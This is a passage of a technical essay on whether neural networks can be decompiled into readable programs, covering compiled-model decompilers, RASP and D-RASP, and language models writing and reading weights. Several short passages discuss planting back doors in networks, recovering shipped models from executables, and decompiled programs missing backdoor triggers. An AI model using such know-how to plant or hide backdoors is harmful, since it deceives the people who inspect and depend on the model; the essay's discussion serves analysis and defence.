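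A third proposal, a draft by Aigars Mahinovs (2025), treated the training data as an intermediate product, like the temporary files a compiler makes, and the description of the data as the real source. It would also have required developers to provide a way to modify the finished model directly if retraining was too expensive to be practical.

Debian did not vote on any of these. Zhou withdrew the original proposal in May 2025, explaining in *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025) that the community was not ready. Zhou also planned to plant a back door in a small network and wanted to know how anyone would remove it by modifying the matrices, if the matrices really were the preferred form. Hartman's supporters could answer that they would remove it with further training rather than edit numbers by hand. But they would first have to know that the back door was there, which was Allbery's point. Mahinovs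 (2025) also withdrew the third option and suggested returning to the question after more research.

The question was still open in late 2026. That August, Debian voted on a *General Resolution* (2026) about contributions that people make with AI tools. The winning option neither endorses nor prohibits such tools, and it does not settle whether weights can count as source code. The Open Source Initiative reviewed the first ten months of its definition in its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025), and in November 2026 people on its forum were discussing what should come after version 1.0.

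Both debates are about what people need to change, rebuild or inspect a model. Hartman is probably right about how people usually modify large models, and Allbery is right that this leaves out much of what source code is for. But even with the training data Allbery demands, people would learn how developers made a network but not the steps by which it turns an input into an output.

### Decompiling a compiled network

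In one case, a neural network does have an original in the ordinary sense. Developers who want to run a network on a phone or another small device can use a deep learning compiler, such as TVM or GLOW, to turn it into an executable, a binary that runs directly. The compiler starts from a model file that lists the network's operators (large steps, such as adding two arrays of numbers), their settings, the connections between them and the weights. Because this file exists before compilation, a decompiler can try to recover it and researchers can check the result against the original.

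*NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) is a decompiler for such executables. It uses Ghidra to find the function that carries out each operator. A language model, GPT-4o in the main tests, then helps identify the operator from the decompiled code. Optimization complicates this by fusing several operators into one function, much as inlining does in C. For fused operators, NeuroDeX runs the program and traces the data through the function to find which additions and multiplications were fused with the main operation.

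Next it recovers the settings. A convolution, the main operator in many image networks, slides a small square of weights across an image. Its stride is the number of pixels it moves at a time, and its padding is the number of blank pixels added at each edge. For an input of height I and a square of height K, the output height is

O = ⌊(I + 2P − K) / S⌋ + 1,

where P is the padding, S is the stride and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. If I is 224, K is 7 and O is 112, a stride of 2 with a padding of 3 fits. So does a stride of 3 with a padding of 58, which nobody would be likely to choose. NeuroDeX tries small values first and so finds the sensible answer, with the same kind of rule of thumb that ordinary decompilers use.

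Other settings are easier to infer. An operator that averages over a 7-by-7 square multiplies by 0.020408, which is 1/49. The language model usually infers the correct setting from such constants, but it once output 17 instead of 13 for 1/169.

Finally, NeuroDeX runs the executable and records where each function reads and writes its data. If one function reads from where another wrote, the two operators are connected. It can also copy the weights out of memory and put them back in their standard order. One run on any input of the right shape is enough, because every operator in these networks runs on every input. A run of an ordinary program can miss some of its code, as the tests that never reached the last band of `decode6` showed.

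Li and colleagues tested 96 executables made from 12 models, nearly all image classifiers. The weights kept their full precision in 88 of the executables. NeuroDeX correctly identified 99.22% of the operators in executables compiled with TVM and 97.62% in those compiled with GLOW. After the researchers corrected the remaining errors, some by hand, the recovered models gave essentially the same answers and confidence scores as the executables on up to 500 test inputs each.

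The exception was Inceptionv1, compiled with GLOW. Its recovered version chose the same category as the executable only 96.4% of the time, but it agreed with the original model file on every test. Li and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to precision that the compiler had lost. They could tell that the recovered version was closer to the source than to the executable only because they had the source.

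In the other eight executables, the compiler had quantized the weights, which means rounding them to whole numbers on some scale to save memory. If the scale is 0.1, the weights 0.52 and 0.49 both become 5, so the exact originals can't be recovered from the rounded values. In some of these executables, each layer also has its own scale, which the optimizer has combined with other multiplications. NeuroDeX keeps the weights it has recovered and learns only the missing multipliers, using the executable's outputs for 5,000 images.

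The recovered models matched the executable's top answer 72% of the time on average, with a low of 26.4%. Fresh networks with the same architecture, trained on the same 5,000 images, matched it at most 0.6% of the time, so the rounded weights still held most of the information needed to reproduce the executable's answers.

Earlier tools handled fewer cases. DnD (2022) worked on several types of processor but did not handle optimized executables well. BTD (2023) handled them well, but only on x86 processors, and needed a separate classifier for each compiler version. Li and colleagues found that 57.9% of BTD's training examples for TVM were also in its test set. After they removed the overlap and retrained BTD, it identified an average of 55% to 80% of operators, depending on the compiler and its settings. Once the misidentified operators were corrected, BTD's recovered models also matched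 the executables completely, though its analysis took several times as long as NeuroDeX's.

These results are excellent by the standards of ordinary decompilation. A developer could load a recovered model into PyTorch, a common toolkit for neural networks, and retrain it or change its architecture. An attacker could do the same, which is why Li and colleagues present the work as a warning to companies that ship compiled models.

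But the recovered model explains very little. For VGG16, one of the 12 models, it consists of a 41-node graph and 138,357,544 weights. The graph shows where the network multiplies, adds and takes a maximum, but almost everything that distinguishes its 1,000 categories is in the weights. The original file was no clearer, because VGG16's developers also got the weights from training. An interpretability researcher who wants to know how VGG16 recognises an object normally starts with this same graph and these weights.

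## What happens when a network does have a program behind it?

NeuroDeX could recover VGG16's model file, but the file explained little because its weights came from training. When a network is instead built from a known program, researchers can compare the program they recover with the original.

### Transformers compiled from RASP

In 2023 Lindner and colleagues built Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, such as words or letters. Its attention layers move information between positions in the sequence, and its other layers work on each position separately. Tracr's source language, RASP, has operations that match these two kinds of layer.

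For example, a RASP program can calculate what fraction of the letters so far are `x`. It marks every `x` with a 1 and every other letter with a 0. Then, at each position, it selects that position and all earlier ones and averages their marks. For the text `xaxb`, the answers are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, an attention layer does the averaging, and each variable in the program has its own place in the activations. So researchers can test an interpretability method on a network whose workings they already know.

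Thurnherr and Riesen tried to reverse the process in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024). They compiled a large number of RASP programs into networks and trained a separate network to predict each program from the compiled weights. It reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of the programs it predicted did the same thing as the originals. But every network in the test came from the same compiler, so the method may not work on networks made in other ways.

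Others have changed the training instead. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) lists several extensions of Tracr's approach, including a 2023 method by Friedman and colleagues in which gradient descent finds the program. They restricted a transformer so that each attention head reads a few separate variables and writes its result to a new one. Training chooses the variables and operations, and a script then converts the trained network into Python code.

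Nobody planned the resulting program, yet it describes the network exactly, so training can sometimes produce something readable. The restrictions make the script possible. In an ordinary transformer, a head can mix information from any direction in the activations, so the script would have no separate variables to print.

### A hand-built network with a bug

The trading firm Jane Street published a network as a puzzle, with all its weights, and asked people to work out what it did. The network output 0 for almost every input. A university student named Alex noticed that all the weights were whole numbers, so someone must have designed the network by hand. The last two layers compared 16 numbers with 16 fixed values and output 1 only if all matched.

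The network had about 2,500 layers of weights. Alex simplified it much as an optimizing compiler would, by removing units that only copied a value and merging units that had identical inputs. This reduced the network from about 2 million units to 75,000, which was still too many for an automatic solver.

Alex got further by asking what a puzzle designer would have built. The designer would have needed a function that nobody could reverse by brute calculation, and the usual examples are hash functions, which scramble a text into a number of fixed length. The pattern of layer widths repeated 32 times, and many hash functions work in 32 blocks. Alex ran several of them on the same text, compared the results with the network's activations, and found that a hash function called MD5 matched.

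The network also had a bug that produced the wrong hash for texts longer than 32 characters. Alex traced the error to the first seven layers, which store the length of the text in bits. A byte can hold at most 255, so a length of 384 should be stored as the bytes 128 and 1, meaning 128 + 1 × 256. The network instead stored 384 and 0. Alex wrote to the designers and learned that they had not intended this.

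We can call this a bug because the designers wanted the network to compute MD5, which has a published definition. Itay Yona's advice to think like the programmer also worked because the network had a programmer.

### Weights written by a language model

In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, could write the weights of small networks directly, which they called weight-space programming. Astra received the rules and source code of a miniature version of the video game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play. It could not run any code, but in a single reply it wrote a network that scored 517. A network with the same architecture scored 25 after 500 million steps of reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards as it plays.

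Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, describe three days of follow-up work at the Alan Turing Institute. In their three runs, Astra's Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307. Goworek and colleagues suspect that the trained network was a weak baseline, because another team had reported about 679 with better-tuned training, though possibly under different conditions.

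They also checked whether Astra was reproducing a network from its training data by asking it for networks for two new versions of Breakout, one with left and right swapped and the other upside down. The new networks averaged 515 on both versions. The network for ordinary Breakout scored 0.5 on one and 0 on the other, so Astra must have used the code it was given.

Astra's network from the MIT study looks very different from a trained one. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero, and it uses just 6 of the 32 units in its first layer. The weights into the second layer are in the hundreds, up to 1,000, which makes that layer's units behave like on/off switches. In a trained network, nearly every weight is in use, the median size is 0.08, and none is as large as 9.

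Goworek and colleagues think the language models first devise a strategy and then translate it into weights. In support of this, the models could write good programs before they could write good weights. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, wrote a Python program that scored 580 on Breakout, but the networks whose weights it wrote scored only about 31.

Lehmann found the same pattern on 20 unpublished games. Nine language models received each game's source code and wrote both Python players and networks, which then played new levels. Whenever a network written in one attempt solved at least half of the test episodes, the same model's Python player did too. Where the Python player failed, the networks almost always failed as well.

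When the four strongest models could design their own architecture, 93% of the weights they wrote were exactly zero, and 90% of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. The networks built logic out of arithmetic. If x is 0 for false and 1 for true, then

NOT x = 1 − min(max(0, x), 1),

and multiplying two such values gives AND.

Lehmann also tested whether networks worked the way their designs described. For five successful networks, Lehmann predicted the effect of disabling parts that the language model had named, then disabled them. Of 17 predictions, 14 were right. Disabling the part that one model had called a flood fill, which spreads a signal across connected squares, lowered the network's success rate from 97% to 0%.

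Other studies also found familiar designs in the weights. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, had Claude Opus 5.5 write and repair small control networks, such as one that balances a pole. Each network implemented a textbook controller. Oksanen (2026), in *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, had Astra and Claude Fable write steering networks starting from zero weights. These networks were also sparse, had a structure control engineers would recognise, and steered a real tractor.

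Writing weights works much less well when the task has no short program. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits, without showing it any images. It designed detectors for strokes, loops and regions of ink, then matched these against several hand-drawn variants of each digit. Its networks averaged 50% accuracy, far above the 10% expected from guessing. But comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gives 82%, and a trained network with the same architecture reaches 97%.

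### Decompiling the Breakout network

Goworek and colleagues then asked two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra itself, to translate Astra's Breakout network into Python. The models worked separately, and each had the network's weights and architecture and the game's rules and source code. They could use Python to analyse the weights but were told not to run the network or simulate the game. Claude finished in about six minutes and Astra in about four.

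Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that the researchers tested. Over 1,000 games, they scored 502.9 on average, the same as the network. The two models' explanations of how the network works also matched. Two units register the ball's direction. Four others compute the column where it will come down, accounting for bounces off the walls, and the second layer steers the paddle there. The network ignores the bricks. This matches the design that Astra described when it wrote the weights.

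Two further results suggest that the decompilers relied on the weights and did not just write a good Breakout player from the game's source code, which they had. First, Claude and Astra decompiled three weaker Breakout networks, one written by Claude and two by older models. These networks scored 336, 14 and 1, and the recovered programs again matched every move in the tested states. A program that plays well could not match a network that scores 1. Second, they decompiled Astra's network without being told anything about the game, and worked out that the inputs form a 10-by-10 grid.

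This is a much better result than decompilers usually get with C. The recovered programs match the network's behaviour, and their steps match a description that existed before the decompilation. However, that description is not quite source code. Astra's full reasoning is hidden, so there is no original program text to compare with the Python.

One of the two decompilers had also written the network, which may have made its own habits easy to recognise. Claude did equally well, though, and so did GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model that could not write a strong Breakout network itself. The ban on running the network was only an instruction, but another agent checked afterwards and found no violations.

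### Reading trained networks

For the MIT study, Astra had also named the games that four trained networks played. Goworek and colleagues repeated this successfully, then tested Astra on networks they had trained themselves on three new games. In one, the player is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship and dodges its bullets. Another is Whac-A-Mole, where the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the action that normally does nothing. In the third, the player is stuck on the middle row and shoots at targets above and below. Astra received each network's weights in three separate runs and had no tools.

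Astra recovered the layout every time. For Whac-A-Mole, it found nine holes in a three-by-three grid and named the game. An earlier Whac-A-Mole network, with less training, used only six of the holes, and Astra found exactly those six.

But Astra mostly missed the mechanics. It described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it, and it never identified the spaceship as the source of the bullets. It called the asteroid game Frogger in all three runs. In one run on the shooting game, it inferred that "up" and "down" must do something other than move the player, who never leaves the middle row, and correctly suggested firing. It didn't work this out in the other two runs, and in none of the three did it identify that shots that miss wrap around the screen.

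Layout is easier to read because each first-layer weight belongs to a known square and kind of object. If an object never appears on a square during training, the weights for that combination get no gradient, so they stay small. A person can see much the same pattern in a heatmap of the weights. But to learn what an action does, a reader has to follow the numbers through the later layers.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found a similar gap in image classifiers. One network had learned to classify the photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten numbered categories. In the usual order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the others are animals. Claude Opus 5.5 received about 125,000 weights as text, without tools or category names, and it recognised the dataset and found the split between vehicles and animals in the last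 layer.

Ahmed then renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7. Apart from the numbering, the network computed the same things as before. Claude found the new group of four, but it named the outputs as if they were in the usual order. All nine pairs of categories that it interpreted were wrong. For example, it called the automobile and truck a deer and a horse. Claude had read the grouping from the weights but supplied the names from memory, as Decaf did when it called an ordinary number `area`.

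Another network classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy. Claude correctly linked a feature that responds to green with the output for trees, but it mistook the images for animal photographs and labeled that output "frog".

Ahmed ran the renumbering test only once and asked which dataset the network had learned from, which encouraged Claude to think of famous ones. But Kundu's repeated tests suggest the same conclusion. In all 15 runs on small language models, Claude correctly identified an attention head that copies earlier text. When asked what language the models had learned from, it answered "English" all 15 times, although some of them had learned from Python code or from Japanese in Roman letters.

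### How the two tests differed

The tests differed in several ways besides whether the network had a program behind it, so they don't establish that language models can decompile networks with a program behind them but not trained ones.

| | Astra's Breakout network | Trained networks for new games |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in use | 815 | Nearly all of about 17,000 |
| Rules and source code supplied | Yes, except in one repeat | No |
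| Python for analysing the weights | Yes | No |
| What the language model had to do | Write an equivalent program | Describe the game |

The number of weights alone could account for much of the gap. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, had Astra read networks trained to predict whether simulated patients would die. They had planted a relationship in the data for Astra to find. Without tools, it succeeded in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights. On networks with 3,457 weights, it found one kind of relationship in only one of three runs. The Breakout network has 815 active weights, which is much closer to the smaller size, and the trained game networks have well over 3,457.

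Tools matter too. *Weight Oracles* (2026) describes a language model trained to predict a small transformer's output from its weights. It reports that the model could not learn to chain several multiplication steps in one pass, and concludes that this was the obstacle, rather than access to the weights. Astra and Claude faced the same difficulty when they read the trained networks by hand.

Some trained networks can still be read. Oksanen gave Astra and Claude Fable a trained steering network with 253 weights, and both correctly worked out how it would behave on the tractor. The network was very small, engineers understand the problem it solved well, and the prompt explained what its inputs and outputs meant.

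None of these studies gave an ordinarily trained network the test that Astra's Breakout network passed, and no other study is known to have done so. A fair version would use a trained Breakout network with the same architecture and give the language models the same information and tools. It would also need to limit the length of the Python program, because a program that copied out all 20,486 weights and did the multiplications would match every move without explaining any of them.

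### The nearest tests on trained networks

Liu and Yang came closest. They gave Astra a calculator and asked it to write a short formula that reproduced a trained network's predictions. On networks of up to 38,401 weights, Astra found the planted relationship in all 39 runs that had one. Its formulas accounted for 88 to 98% of the variation in the networks' output, but none was exact. An exact match is harder here than in Breakout, where the program only has to choose the same move from a short list.

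Astra did just as well when it was given only the networks' predictions and not their weights. This makes the result less like decompilation than it first appears, because it is possible to fit a formula to a function's outputs without learning how the function computes them.

In these experiments the data had a known formula, even though the networks had no program. In some of the simulated data, for instance, the risk of death on a logarithmic scale included the term

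0.9 × max(l₃ − 6, 0),

where l₃ is a made-up laboratory value, so the risk rose only once l₃ passed 6. Networks trained on this data learned the threshold. They also learned small interactions between l₃ and other laboratory values that were not in the formula. A program that described these networks faithfully would have to include the interactions. The formula behind the data was therefore not the program of the network, although it would be tempting to treat it as the original.

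Lehmann's study lets us compare written and trained weights on the same task and architecture. A network trained on every level, including the test levels, solved 90% of the test episodes. When Lehmann changed which colour stood for which kind of object, its success rate fell to 26%, while that of Astra's written networks did not fall.

The first layers help to explain why. Most of the written detectors that read colour treat many colours alike, so a single rule can describe what they do. Every detector in a trained first layer treats each of the 16 colours differently, so a faithful program for the trained network would probably have to be longer, but Lehmann did not try to decompile either kind of network.

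### Edits that have source code

A trained network can also acquire a known program for one small part of what it does. In Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *WeightCode*, Claude Opus 5.5 writes a program that changes a trained network's weights to add a new ability. If W stands for the existing weights and I for information about the new task, the program p computes the new weights as

W′ = p(W, I).

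In one experiment, a transformer learned to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. It saw "jump" only on its own during training and failed every command that combined "jump" with other words. Claude's program moved the network's internal representation of "jump" to the average of those for "walk", "look" and "run", and set the weights that produce the jumping action. This changed 257 weights and raised the success rate on the combined commands from 0 to 99.8%, without affecting the old commands.

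The program is more useful than the list of changed numbers. Li and colleagues ran ten such programs on five other image classifiers with the same architecture but different random starting weights. On average, each program achieved between 83% and 110% of its original improvement, because it measured each network and worked out changes to suit it. Copying the original changes into the other networks did almost nothing. Similarly, a change to source code survives recompiling, but the same change made directly to one binary may not fit another.

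People can read, edit and rerun Claude's program for "jump". But the program works only because the network learned in training to handle "walk", "look" and "run" correctly in combinations.

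## Is it enough for a recovered program to behave as the network does?

Suppose that training produces a network with one input, two hidden units and an output that adds them together:

N(x) = ReLU(0.98x) + ReLU(−1.03x)

ReLU(z) is the usual name for max(0, z), the operation in the XOR network. For an input of 10, the first unit gives 9.8 and the second gives 0, so the output is 9.8. For −10, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives 10.3.

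An obvious recovered program is "return the absolute value of x", which gives 10 in both cases. Another returns 0.98x if x is at least 0, and −1.03x otherwise. The second program matches the network exactly on every input, while the first does so only at zero. But most people would learn more from the first, and it is never off by more than 3% of the size of x.

It isn't clear whether the difference between 0.98 and 1.03 is an error or part of the program. If the training examples were absolute values, we could say the network learned them slightly wrong, but the formula behind the data is not the network's program, as the networks trained on simulated patients showed. Someone who uses N to find which of two numbers is further from zero will get the wrong answer for 10 and −9.6, because the outputs are 9.8 and 9.888. But if the data described a machine that uses more power in reverse than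 going forward, the asymmetry might be what the developers wanted. A comment or a specification could settle the question for ordinary software, but a network's weights don't show which behavior was intended.

### Exact equivalence is cheap

Writing out a network's weights as arithmetic always gives a program that behaves as the network does, but the program is as hard to understand as the weights. DeCompCert's certified C is also hard to read, although its developers had to work to make it equivalent.

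Exact equivalence also doesn't determine which program to prefer. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) gives two Python programs extracted from a network trained to add the last five numbers in a list. Both return the same answer for every list. One keeps the last five numbers in five variables and adds them. The other starts its variables at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0 and combines them in ways that look meaningless.

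The clearer program came from MIPS, a method that works on recurrent networks. These networks read a list one item at a time and update a set of numbers, the hidden state, after each one. MIPS looks for the smallest network that solves a task perfectly in testing. It then simplifies the weights with transformations that leave the outputs unchanged, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. Next, it checks whether the hidden states fall into clusters or onto a regular grid. If they do, it replaces them with bits or whole numbers and searches for short formulas that describe the updates.

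In a network that adds two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four tight clusters. MIPS converted these to two bits, one for the current digit of the answer and one for the carry, and produced a Python program that adds by carrying, as children learn to do at school. Michaud and colleagues then proved that this program adds any two binary numbers correctly, but their proof does not cover the original network.

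MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. A task counted as solved if the Python program performed it with 100% accuracy, and the researchers had kept only tasks that the network also performed with 100% accuracy. The score therefore provides little information about inputs on which the network might go wrong. Some failures came from having to make everything discrete. In one task, a few entries in the table of hidden states had the wrong whole number, so no simple formula fit the table. In others, the network stored information as continuous values.

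Rounding a network's weights means deciding which of its details are errors. For example, MIPS would round a weight of 0.995 to 1 but leave 0.98 and 1.03 unchanged.

### Rewriting a transformer as a program

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, start from an exact program and then shorten it. Their method applies to small transformers built like OpenAI's GPT-2 and trained in the standard way. The programs are written in D-RASP, a version of the RASP language that Tracr compiles.

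A D-RASP program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`, which record the token at each position and the position itself. It has four main operations:

| Operation | What it does | Matching part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| `select` | Scores how much each position should draw on itself and each earlier one | Attention |
| `aggregate` | Averages a variable over those positions, weighted by the scores | Attention |
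| `element_wise_op` | Applies a function at each position separately | The layers between attention layers |
| `project` | Turns a variable into scores for the possible next tokens | Output |

One part of a transformer does not fit this scheme. Layer normalization rescales a list of activations x by dividing by their standard deviation, which changes from input to input. Huang and colleagues assume that a fixed multiplier can replace the division:

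(x − x̄)γ / √(σ² + ε) + β  becomes  (x − x̄)γ′ + β

Here x̄ is the average of the activations, σ² is their variance and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training determines γ and β, and γ′ is the new multiplier.

They prove that if this replacement changes nothing, the transformer has a D-RASP program that gives the same output for every input, and that anyone can work out the program from the weights. The proof multiplies out brackets. The first layer receives a sum of a token part t and a position part p. An attention score multiplies two such sums, and

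(t + p)(t′ + p′) = tt′ + tp′ + pt′ + pp′,

so one score becomes four `select` lines. The output of the attention head splits into a token part and a position part as well, and the next layer has more terms to multiply out.

This still writes out the weights as arithmetic, but most of the pieces now refer to tokens and positions, which people can understand, instead of arbitrary directions in the activations. The disadvantage is that the program is very long, at 16,201,616 lines for a transformer with four layers and four attention heads per layer. The number of variables grows tenfold with each layer, from 2 to 20,000, and the last layer alone needs 4 × 2,000², or 16 million, `select` lines to compare every pair of variables in every head.

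That figure is for a version in which each `element_wise_op` has been broken into functions of a single variable. The researchers have to fit these functions to the network, so this version may not be exact. The program that the theorem guarantees would have 331,700 lines by their formula for program length.

### How the method shortens the program

Huang and colleagues then look for a small part of the program that does the same job. They put an adjustable gate on each connection. A closed gate replaces whatever would have passed through with a constant, which tests whether the connection has any effect on the output. Gradient descent sets the gates to make this total as small as possible:

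(difference from the original network's output) + λ × (number of open connections)

The number λ sets the penalty for each connection. Raising it shortens the program, but a shorter program may match the network badly. The researchers try many values and keep the best programs at each length. Because the full program is too big to handle, they first prune large groups of lines and then divide what remains into smaller groups.

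Finally, they try to replace the learned tables and functions in the remaining lines with simple ones from a library, such as "select the same token" or "select the previous position".

They judge the result by match accuracy, the share of tested inputs on which the program gives the same answer as the network. They count decompilation as successful if some pruned program reaches 90%, and they choose the shortest one that does. They say they chose the 90% threshold by common sense.

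One of their tasks is to find the most frequent letter in a string. They trained a one-layer network for it, whose D-RASP translation has 56 lines, and the four-layer network with 16,201,616. Both shrank to three lines, which are roughly:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The first line has no selectors, so it averages over all the tokens equally, as the researchers' project page, LaCoCo Lab's *Decompiling Transformers*, explains. For the string `abbc`, ignoring the markers at either end, `a1` holds a share of 1/4 for `a`, 1/2 for `b` and 1/4 for `c`. The second line uses each letter's share as its score, and the third turns the scores into probabilities, so the program answers `b`.

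The final program for the one-layer network got about 100% of the test strings right but matched the network on only 99%. The network got 1.6% of the longest strings wrong, so in most of the mismatches the program was probably right and the network wrong. These mismatches still count against the program because match accuracy measures agreement with the network, not correctness.

### Results on tasks and formal languages

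Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150 tokens. A network "length-generalizes" if it still works on inputs longer than those it trained on, and they set the threshold at 90% accuracy on the longest group of inputs. The researchers measured match accuracy on random inputs of up to 150 tokens.

Some of the tasks were algorithmic, such as sorting and copying. Others used formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, and required the network to identify which symbols could come next at every point in a string. The table counts tasks by whether the best network for each task length-generalized.

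| | Decompiled, if the network length-generalized | Decompiled, if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages | 9 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

One of the successes was the language of brackets nested at most four deep. The recovered program works out what share of the text so far consists of opening brackets, closing brackets and the marker at the start. Another opening bracket may follow only if

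(opening − closing) < 4 × (start marker).

There is only ever one start marker, so its share tells the program how much a single symbol counts for.

For brackets nested at most 2 or 12 deep, the networks weighted opening and closing brackets differently. The recovered programs kept this difference, which made them more complicated. Someone content to call N(x) an absolute value might say that all three simply count brackets.

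The number of lines can make a program look simpler than it is. The sorting program has five lines, but one contains a table with more than 22,000 entries and another a learned function that nothing in the library could replace. A nine-line program for copying strings compares every possible group of three symbols with every other. With 16 symbols, that requires a table of more than 16 million entries, far more than the network has weights. The table follows a pattern that people can describe in a sentence, but the program would still have nine lines if it didn't. Overall, the library supplied only 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the functions applied at each position.

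Using the library's simpler tables and functions can also make a program less accurate. Match accuracy fell from 92% to 80% for a program that answers three interleaved questions about whether 0 or 1 is more common, and from 94% to 86% for one that counts from one number to another. The researchers include both among their decompiled programs, so the 90% threshold does not apply to every program they present.

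### Is there no short program, or is the method too narrow?

Huang and colleagues don't regard the networks they could not decompile as failures of their method. They think networks that fail on longer inputs probably rely on a disorderly mix of rules of thumb, so no short program exists to be found.

This has some theoretical support. C-RASP is a simpler relative of RASP whose programs count symbols and compare the counts. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves that no C-RASP program can tell whether a string contains an even number of 1s, even with some extra information about positions. Huang and colleagues' network for that task did badly on long strings, and they could not decompile it. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports the same pattern more widely, with transformers reliably handling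 longer inputs for languages that have a C-RASP program and consistently failing for languages that do not. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive framework its authors know of, but also lists several problems with the framework.

But failing to find a program does not prove that there was none to find. The best reason for doubt is that decompilation failed on five formal languages even though the network generalized to inputs longer than those it was trained on. In all five cases, the obstacle was layer normalization, because no fixed multiplier could replace its division.

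One of the five was the language of brackets nested at most three deep. This language has a short D-RASP program, since we can change the 4 to a 3 in the program for depth four. Another was the language of strings of `a` whose length is a multiple of four. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* gives a three-line program for multiples of two, and the same idea works for four. The two networks may have solved their tasks in a messier way, or they may have done something simple that depends on the division in layer normalization, which this method can't handle. Huang and colleagues accept that their method could miss a short program for this reason, but they think this is uncommon.

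Opposing evidence comes from a third language, which contains the strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0. It has no C-RASP program, yet the network scored 100% at every length tested. Huang and colleagues suspect that their random test strings were too easy to expose the network's mistakes.

They also looked again at six networks that were nearly perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but did badly on longer ones. This time, the programs had to match the networks only on the shorter inputs. Three of the six networks could then be decompiled, while the other three still had match accuracies near zero. So for half of these networks, the earlier failure to decompile came from the choice of inputs. However, the recovered programs would not explain why the networks fail on longer inputs, because they don't match the networks there.

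The link between length generalization and decompilation also has exceptions. For each of eight tasks, the researchers trained ten networks that differed only in their random seeds. All ten length-generalized on one copying task but only seven could be decompiled, while on the interleaved task two could be decompiled even though none length-generalized. Huang and colleagues' explanation is convincing for checking whether the number of 1s is even, where theory, performance and decompilation all agree. For the five languages, the evidence doesn't show whether the networks are complicated or the method is too limited.

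### Why researchers accept a 10% mismatch

A decompiled C function such as `decode6` counts as wrong if it disagrees with the original on a single input, but Huang and colleagues count a program as a success even if it disagrees with the network on one input in ten.

Part of the reason is that people want the program for different purposes. Someone who decompiles a binary may want to recompile it, repair it or search it for security flaws, and an attacker needs only one input on which the recovered program is wrong. Someone who studies a network already has an exact version that runs, so they want a program they can understand and may accept some errors to get one. Networks also have no specification like the C standard that defines which parts of their behaviour matter.

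Match accuracy is also stricter than it sounds, because an input counts as a match only if the program and the network agree at every scored position. If they agreed at 99.9% of positions, with the disagreements scattered at random, they would match on only about 90% of inputs with 100 scored positions.

Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) show in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* that a program's accuracy can depend heavily on whether it is scored by symbol or by complete answer. They used Friedman and colleagues' restricted transformers, which a script can convert to Python. On a version of addition with hints, their basic program got 91.52% of individual output symbols right but only 39.66% of complete answers.

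High match accuracy doesn't show that the mismatches are harmless. If a network has a backdoor triggered by one input in a million, a program that leaves it out will lose almost no match accuracy. A security analyst would reject that program, but it might satisfy someone who only wants to know how the network usually works.

### Rare inputs

Lee and colleagues found a real error of this kind. They trained a network to replace each symbol in a list with the number of times it occurs, and the extracted program answered every sampled test correctly. But when they gave it seven copies of the symbol 4, it answered 6 at every position. The code showed that the program had correctly counted seven, but 7 was not among its possible answers because no training example had needed it.

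They then checked a second network, with the same configuration, on all 335,922 lists of one to seven symbols drawn from an alphabet of six. It got 42 of them wrong, and in each of those lists one symbol occurred six or seven times. Only about one in 46,656 random lists of seven symbols consists of a single repeated symbol, so a random test can easily miss such cases.

The program "count how often each symbol occurs" therefore agrees with the second network on 99.99% of these lists. It is an excellent account of the network by Huang and colleagues' threshold, but it is wrong by the standard for decompiled software because it leaves out the rare lists on which the network behaves differently. Someone looking for bugs would want to know about those lists. When the researchers added training examples with larger counts, all five retrained networks answered every list correctly.

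Even an exact program written as code can be hard to understand. In another task, the program had to list symbols from most to least frequent. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, it should have answered 4, 3, 1, but it answered 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the second 4 to a line that correctly counts four 4s. A learned weight turns that count into a penalty of 8.584 for 3, the right answer, and 1.445 for 4. They could explain individual mistakes this way but did not recover the program's whole method of ranking.

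Small differences inside a network can also greatly change its output. Friedman's method begins with soft choices, such as a mixture of several variables, and gradually sharpens them until each selects one variable. Partway through training on addition, one of Lee and colleagues' networks got 90.50% of complete answers right. The program extracted at that point, with every choice forced to be sharp, got the answer digits right only 14.16% of the time. Replacing 0.98 and 1.03 with 1 does little harm in N(x), but similar changes may not be harmless in a larger network.

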